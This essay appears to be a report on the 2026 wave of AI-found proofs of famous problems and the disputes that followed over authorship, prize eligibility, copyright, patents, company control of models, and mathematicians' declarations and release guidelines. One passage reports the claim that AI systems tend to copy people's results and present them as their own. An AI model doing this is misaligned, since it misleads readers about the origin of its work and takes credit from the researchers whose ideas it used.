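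Alpöge describes himself as having discovered the proof "working with Claude". In the note, he thanks 17 people by name, including his doctoral supervisor Manjul Bhargava, without explaining what each did. He promises to give proper credit in a later paper. Others have started to name the model too. Rubinstein writes of the "Alpöge/Claude proof", and *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, which extended the proof to more number fields, refers to "the method of Alpöge and Claude". Its only listed author is the company Axiom Math. A company, unlike a model, can be held legally responsible for a paper, but readers don't learn which people chose the problem or whom to ask about the argument.

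Some mathematicians fear that companies will take credit for people's work. In August, students planned a "Mathathon" at the California Institute of Technology, where 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that several thousand people signed a letter against it, partly because they thought AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". After talks with their critics, the students changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results, and both companies dropped out. Such proofs are less useful for a company's publicity, but they might do more to help people understand the theorems.

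Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a strict way to divide credit between people and machines. When judging a paper as human research, we would subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The remaining credit might be for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, introducing a new concept or organizing a theory. Authors would also disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, rather than advertise a product.

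By this measure Alpöge would get credit for his early choices of direction but not for the thousands of pages that followed, which seems about right. But the rule is hard on people who work without AI. A student who spends a year on a lemma could lose all credit for it if a model released the week before can prove it in an hour. Credit would also depend on when somebody judges the paper, unless they judge it by the tools available when it was written.

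### Credit for the work that models learned from

Every AI proof also depends on the work of people who never used the model. Buckmaster says the ideas behind his approach to the fluid equations came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not from him or an AI system, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. He could credit them because he had read their papers and knew which ideas he was using. A model trained on millions of texts may use an idea with no record of its source. Scientific American mentions AI's tendency to copy people's results and present them as its own. James Maynard therefore praised Anthropic for crediting earlier work when it announced Claude's result on primes in August.

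A human author who used a recent and unusual idea without citing it would be in trouble with colleagues, and it is reasonable to expect the same citation from whoever publishes an AI proof. They can search the literature for the proof's main steps before releasing it, though that is a lot of work for hundreds of manuscripts at once. The case for credit is weaker when a proof uses only common techniques. Crediting everybody whose work went into a model's training would be close to crediting nobody, and people don't credit all their sources either. Nobody cites the teacher who taught them induction, and mathematicians often forget where they first met a trick.

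Citations matter more to young mathematicians than to established ones like Connes, who will not suffer if a paper does not cite him. A young mathematician whose one good idea appears uncredited in a company's manuscript could lose a job, because committees look at who has used a candidate's work.

### Who could receive the million dollars

Under its 2018 rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for a Millennium Prize only after the solution has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it. So nobody can receive a prize for any of the 2026 proofs before the second half of 2028. The rules do not deal with solutions found by AI, so the institute would have to decide how to apply them.

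OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. Altman says the company offered to suggest that Buckmaster and Alpöge receive it, but OpenAI cannot give away either the prize or priority. The institute's advisers recommend who receives the prize. They may consider whether a solution relied crucially on earlier published ideas and may include the people behind those ideas in the award, which could matter for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

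They would first have to decide which solution counts. Scientific American points out that OpenAI solved the problem as written, but that some mathematicians may regard the outside force as a loophole. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November result avoids that objection because it uses no outside force. If its starting motion meets the official conditions, it also proves statement C, with the force set to zero. The institute might have to choose between the first proof that satisfies the wording and the first that answers the question most people were asking.

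For the Riemann hypothesis, the obstacle is publication, since no journal could sensibly print 17 million lines of Lean. Perelman posted his papers online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal, but other mathematicians published detailed accounts of his argument, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. A readable account of Alpöge's proof by somebody else might overcome the obstacle in the same way. When Perelman declined the money, he said that Richard Hamilton, whose method he had used, had contributed no less than he had.

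### What copyright and patents protect

Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the theorem or the method. The US Copyright Act excludes any idea, procedure, principle or discovery, whatever form it is expressed in. A textbook writer can stop others from copying a page that uses a rectangle of dots to explain why the product of two odd numbers is odd, but not from drawing the same rectangle and explaining it in their own words. When there is practically only one way to write something, as with the formula for the Jacobian counterexample, copyright doesn't protect the wording either.

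In the United States, a text also needs a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had listed no human author. In a January 2025 report on that question, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control over the result to make them its authors, even if they revise the prompts many times. People can still own what they add, such as passages they write themselves or a creative arrangement of the material.

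Most of OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a single prompt, so US copyright probably covers little of their text. Someone who posted one under their own name would still be committing plagiarism, which universities and journals judge separately from copyright. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis may also have little protection, although Alpöge guided Claude far more closely and a court might find some human authorship in the result. Masullo's manuscript, a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis, has full protection because a person wrote every page.

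British law gives more protection to whoever runs the model. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated text can have copyright for 50 years even if it has no human author. The law treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for creating the text as its author. OpenAI built the model and wrote the prompts for the October release, so it would be the obvious candidate. It is less clear who made the arrangements when a mathematician prompts a company's model. Lawyers also disagree about whether such a text can be original enough to qualify, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. In both Britain and America, copyright protects only the wording.

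Patents can protect methods, but not abstract mathematics. In 1972 the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on a way of converting numbers from one binary code to another, because it would in effect have been a patent on the mathematical formula. In 1981 the same court allowed a patent on a process for curing rubber that used a well-known equation to decide when to open the mould. The inventors could stop others from using that process but not from using the equation.

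A theorem about primes is therefore free to use, although a particular encryption device based on it might qualify for a patent. The RSA encryption system, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, had an American patent from 1983 until 2000. But an inventor must also be human, as another American court ruled in Thaler's case in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023. If a model conceived the whole invention, nobody could patent it in either country, so a company might prefer to keep it secret.

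### What a company can still control

Secrecy gives AI companies more power over these proofs than copyright or patents do. They can't stop anyone from using a published theorem, but they decide who may use the model that proved it. Bubeck says he wanted to offer Buckmaster and Alpöge access to OpenAI's internal model so that they could try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to do that when one of them worked for Anthropic. A mathematician's choice of employer could affect which problems they can solve.

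Companies also hold most of the evidence about how a proof came about. OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts for the Navier–Stokes work, but those are only a small part of the record, which also includes 2.7 million messages between the agents working on the problem. Those messages might show where the idea for the vortex came from and whether it resembles anything in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Without a lawsuit, outsiders can see them only if OpenAI releases them.

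A company can also control, at least partly, when a proof is announced. Alpöge says the Riemann proof came together late on a Sunday night, which would have been 15 November, and that he then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he could announce it. Torres quotes Alpöge as saying there was "a constraint to respect". He posted the proof that Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in what 凤凰网 describes as the largest stock-market listing in history. Alpöge does not say what the constraint was, but the listing is the obvious candidate. He called the timing horrible, rejected the cynical explanation for it, and said that refusing to wait any longer was his own decision.

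## What mathematicians have asked of the AI companies

Copyright and patent law don't require an AI company to explain how it found a proof or to let anyone else use the model that found it, so mathematicians have mostly had to ask for both. They did so in three public statements between June and September 2026. The models were improving so fast that each statement had to deal with a different situation.

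### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University to discuss the use of machines in mathematical research. A working group of sixteen, including Michael Harris and Bartosz Naskręcki, then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed it. More than 2,300 people had signed it by mid-June (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*), and its *Signatories* page listed 4,440 names in July.

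The working group wanted to preserve three norms. Every result should have authors who take responsibility for it, nobody should need private knowledge or equipment to understand an argument, and mathematicians should choose their own questions. The group feared that companies would undermine these norms by publicizing results before anyone could examine them and by drawing researchers towards questions that suit AI.

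The group also explains why AI companies are interested in mathematics. When a model attempts a proof in Lean, the kernel accepts or rejects it without anyone having to mark it. A company can repeat this as often as it likes and train the model on the verdicts, hoping that the model will also get better at reasoning in general. Someone who adds theorems to Mathlib may therefore be helping to train a general model that other people use for surveillance or war. For this reason, the group asks mathematicians to choose their tools carefully, even if using a less powerful one takes longer.

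The group asks the AI companies to at least meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. Most of its recommendations are for mathematicians and their institutions. Researchers should disclose the software and computing power they used, make a real effort to credit earlier work, and never list a machine as an author. Professional societies should insist on peer review, and might require a human description of the main argument in any proof a machine found. The group also wants authors to be able to keep their papers out of training data, and governments to fund public computing and laboratories that don't depend on industry.

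Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the Leiden Declaration and supported most of its text, but commented on its website that allowing only human authors was already unrealistic. Less than six months later, Axiom published its paper on the extended Riemann hypothesis and listed itself as the only author.

The companies' record on disclosure is mixed. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist in the working group, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the methods or human-written prompts behind its unit distance result (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2026). His complaint seems too harsh about the prompt, which OpenAI's paper includes in full. OpenAI had also let outside experts check the proof before announcing it, which is close to what the declaration recommends. Later announcements were generally hastier. Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample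 on X and the Riemann proof on his own website, both without an ordinary paper.

### The declaration by 25 Fields medallists

The medallists wrote their declaration in about a week and published it on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult other mathematicians, as the Leiden group had done. Even so, nearly 8,000 people had endorsed it by 22 September, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). The medallists' fame must have helped, and it may also have helped that the declaration requires very little of its signatories.

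In AI research, a system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what people want from it. The medallists apply the word to the companies. Mathematicians want to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena, and have used famous problems to measure their progress. A solution used to be "a certain sign of new insights", and other people would study those insights and simplify them enough to teach to students. AI companies use the same problems as benchmarks, so for them a correct solution may be enough.

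The two aims used to lead to the same work, but the medallists think AI has separated them. For example, a supervisor often gives a student a problem mainly to develop the student's skills. If a model solves it overnight, the supervisor has an answer, but the student has learned very little. The medallists fear that the mass production of true-or-false answers could similarly "destroy fertile ground" for the whole subject.

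Their complaint about haste is easy to support, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had just released papers they considered badly written. The warning about fertile ground is more speculative. Within a week of OpenAI's October release, Thorner had extended one of its results to every number field, so at least some mass-produced theorems give people new problems to work on. But a famous result in number theory attracts experts quickly, and the medallists may be right about the hundreds of less famous ones.

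The medallists say AI could improve and speed up genuine mathematical study, and their declaration doesn't reject it. They want companies, mathematicians and society to deal with these issues urgently, but they make no specific demands about how, so nobody can really measure whether a company has complied. The declaration's most visible effect was that OpenAI approached several mathematicians for advice.

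### How AGMAI came about

OpenAI wanted an external advisory board. The mathematicians it approached agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The group, AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Ravi Vakil, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. They take no payment, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company but cannot require companies to follow it.

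On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not publish the proofs, and AGMAI's urgent task was to advise the company on how to do so.

Hairer, who had also signed the medallists' declaration, expected criticism for joining. He knew that companies could ignore the group or use its advice for publicity. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice if they refused to explain what good practice was, and a refusal would have let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been interested, and that mathematicians would do better to organize themselves and learn about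 the new tools. Events in October gave some support to both views.

### What AGMAI asked for and what OpenAI did

AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the advice is for companies that continue such testing. The recommendations had the support of "a clear plurality", which could mean less than half of those who replied.

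If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the result, the company should still release it as soon as possible. This differs considerably from the Leiden Declaration, which assumes that a human author can vouch for every paper. In return, the company has to search the literature for related ideas, have a model rewrite the proof in a conventional style, and pay for the work of understanding it. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, gives grants and conferences as examples of that support.

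OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on the advice. We can compare the two:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | All the results came from a model that OpenAI had not released |
| Release results as soon as possible | OpenAI published them within a week of the advice |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, but kept earlier versions public |
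| Give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the estimated cost for each result | OpenAI gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Fewer than half of the manuscripts had a Lean proof of the main result |
| Say how the company chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
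| Fund human understanding, and let outside non-profits decide how to spend the money | OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did best on speed, which also suited its own interests. Formalizing everything would have delayed the release, and AGMAI allowed partial formalization as long as the company stated clearly what it had formalized. The missing prompts are harder to excuse. Most results came from a single prompt, so publishing all the prompts would have taken almost no effort. Outsiders could then have seen, for example, whether a problem came with a hint about which answer was right.

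Constantin reports that AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. The group did not grade OpenAI on how far it had followed AGMAI's recommendations. It said that mathematicians as a whole would have to judge that, according to *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026), which retells a report in Nature.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao reposted on his blog on 7 October, accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's main request. It called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association was right about AGMAI's opening request, but OpenAI could correctly reply that AGMAI had later told it to publish quickly. Hairer had predicted that companies would present AGMAI's advice in whatever way suited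 them.

AGMAI's advice also applied to Anthropic, which followed it only in part when Alpöge released the Riemann proof in November. He had used an unreleased model but provided a complete Lean proof, which OpenAI had done for only some of its results. He did not publish a readable version because he thought the AI's writing was too bad. AGMAI had already accepted that current models might not write well enough, but said companies still had to do their best with them and that experts would need support to improve the result.

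### Fast release and overtaken projects

Kevin Buzzard supported OpenAI's decision to publish before people had checked or understood everything. He argued that it is a waste for people to keep trying to prove a theorem that somebody has already proved. If three students in different countries are working on a problem that a company's model has already solved, they lose a combined three months of work for every month the company waits to publish.

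For fifteen days before the release, OpenAI had said that it had solved more than 100 problems but had not published the solutions. Mathematicians working on a well-known problem had reason to wonder whether their project was already pointless, and they could not find out until the release.

According to the Nature report that 王 retells, quite a few people complained on social media that OpenAI had overtaken their research. Alpöge acknowledged that some mathematicians might have to end projects early and that there would be regrettable cases, though he also called the release a momentous event in the history of mathematics. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was shocked by the number of papers and asked why OpenAI had published hundreds of solutions at once.

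The best-documented cases involve established projects rather than students' theses. Buckmaster and Alpöge rushed out their results on fluids after hearing about OpenAI's work, and Alessandro Masullo's supporters released his unfinished draft because of Alpöge's proof. A slower announcement by the company would not necessarily have helped in either case, and it would not have made Masullo first, because his draft had a fatal gap.

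In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, urges mathematicians not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future. Chu was responding to an AI result on a question that Mikhail Gromov raised in 1999, whether every group is sofic. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as we like. Chu had first heard of the question as an undergraduate and was not working on it, but describes waking up to a message from a friend that OpenAI's model Astra had found a group that isn't sofic, and being shocked and then angry.

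In October, by contrast, Roman Sauer found his favourite trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick is to replace a curved space with an object made of layers and apply this to problems where nobody would expect it. In Proofs and Prompts, he called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. They made his technique more useful, although he might have hoped to find those uses himself.

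Buzzard's argument seems right about results that already exist. Most of the harm to an overtaken student comes from the solution itself, and keeping it secret adds to the loss. But the argument doesn't show that companies should produce so many solutions, which was AGMAI's first objection. Buzzard also treats repeated work as pure waste, whereas a student who proves a known theorem independently may learn a great deal. However, universities normally expect a doctoral thesis to contain something new.

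### Theses, jobs and journals

The Leiden group and the medallists both worry about young mathematicians. Neither declaration gives figures on abandoned theses, lost jobs or journal submissions, and the accounts of them here come from individuals.

András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he and other mathematicians fear for their jobs. He thinks recent petitions and statements often confuse this fear with the separate question of what mathematical research is for. On 16 November, four days before Alpöge's announcement, a panel at MIT discussed whether mathematicians would still have jobs. Chu (2026) reports in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who helped to write the Leiden Declaration, said mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous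 hundred years. These opinions are informed, but we can't use them to determine how many posts universities will cut or keep.

Ochigame expects the job of mathematicians to change rather than disappear. They might spend more time choosing research directions, inventing definitions and judging which ideas are important. Hiring committees would then have to compare candidates on those skills, which are harder to measure than the number of theorems proved. Guo's proposal to give no credit for anything standard AI tools could reproduce would push committees in the same direction, but much more abruptly.

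*Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026) recommends that students who are starting now make the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". By this standard, a student uses a model well by asking it to explain an unfamiliar theorem, but not by copying a proof without following it. Etingof, a professor at MIT, wrote this in May, before a model could be expected to solve a typical thesis problem, but the advice is still sensible for anyone who wants to understand the solution.

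The Leiden group warned that AI can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones, which puts peer review under pressure. Hairer told Johnson in June that it takes "quite a lot of effort" to convince yourself that an AI proof is right. In the second round of First Proof, the organizers needed 30 experts for 39 solutions. At that rate, refereeing the October release would take roughly 550 experts. The true number might be lower, because many of the manuscripts belong to the same families and some have Lean proofs. This estimate covers only one release and doesn't measure how many AI papers journals are receiving.

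The working group's suggestions for authors would help referees a little. If authors disclose their tools, cite earlier results precisely and supply a formal proof where they can, referees can spend less time on routine checking. But referees still have to decide whether each result is interesting, and authors who work faster can send them more papers to judge.

### Unequal access to the models

AGMAI warned that private models could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". A company's employees could then settle a question in an afternoon while everyone else worked on it for years, and outsiders would not know which questions were worth starting. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) liked several points in the group's advice, including, as he read it, a remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving every mathematician equal access to their best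 models.

*A Modest Proposal*, by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, cites an estimate that OpenAI devoted more than $10 million of resources to Navier–Stokes. By contrast, Alice Barbora Tumpach, a researcher affiliated with the University of Lille, has no professional AI account. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), she suggests that every paper include a paragraph about the resources its author had. Her own says that her permanent post is not in the country where her family lives and that she depends on a competitive scholarship. The Leiden group recommends a similar disclosure for computing, but hers also covers working conditions. Readers might see two similar theorems differently if they knew that one author had a private model and the other had a basic chatbot.

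For most of the October results, though, the main obstacle was probably access to the model rather than money. By Leech and colleagues' estimate, many departments could afford the computing for an average result, at least occasionally, but OpenAI had not released the model. The company said in October that it was working on a responsible release. A release would do more to narrow the gap than another batch of manuscripts, although richer universities could still try more problems.

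### Mathematicians who welcome the change

Tumpach's lack of access hasn't turned her against AI. She describes herself as a woman from a family of immigrants who has hoped for decades for a change in the culture of mathematics, and she thinks AI is now bringing it about. She also expects a "deep clean-up". Her essay is a reminder that the old way of working, which many statements were written to defend, did not suit everyone equally well.

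Juhász welcomes new results for a different reason. He thinks the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He wants people to keep the ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no point in keeping problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, argued in October that there had never been a better time to become a mathematician.

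Supporters and critics engaged directly with each other over the Caltech "Mathathon". Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old student, had the idea. Quanta Magazine reports that he and his friends asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits and expected an offer of about $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount and OpenAI matched it. On the original website, Caltech (2026) promised teams 40 hours to "solve an open problem". To reward understanding as well as answers, leading mathematicians would then question the teams on how well they understood their results, and a second round of prizes would follow after people had had time to check the proofs.

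Tasmin Chu drafted the open letter against it. Then Tao and Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, got the organizers talking with some of the signatories. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results. The organizers accepted, and one of them, Brian Zhao, said they had realized that "you didn't have to solve an open problem to push mathematics forward". Tao thought the two sides had disagreed less than early reports suggested.

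The change addressed several of the objections. No student would lose a thesis problem to the event, since the theorems already had proofs. After OpenAI and Anthropic left, neither could advertise the teams' work as its own success. The trading firm XTX Markets and a non-profit led by Tao replaced them as supporters. The participants would still use AI, which some critics of the companies might not accept in any form, but the two sides were able to issue a joint statement in late September.

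Zhao has been collecting long, difficult proofs for the teams to improve. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof that every finite simple group with an odd number of elements is cyclic, an important step towards the classification of finite simple groups. It fills the entire autumn 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*, at more than 250 pages. Specialists have since simplified parts of it, but it is still very long, so a clear, short proof would be an achievement even though nobody doubts the theorem.

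By Zhao's count, about 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter against the original event, and about 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. The organizers moved the event to mid-November and planned to give some teams another two months, into January 2027, to revise and write up their proofs with mentors.
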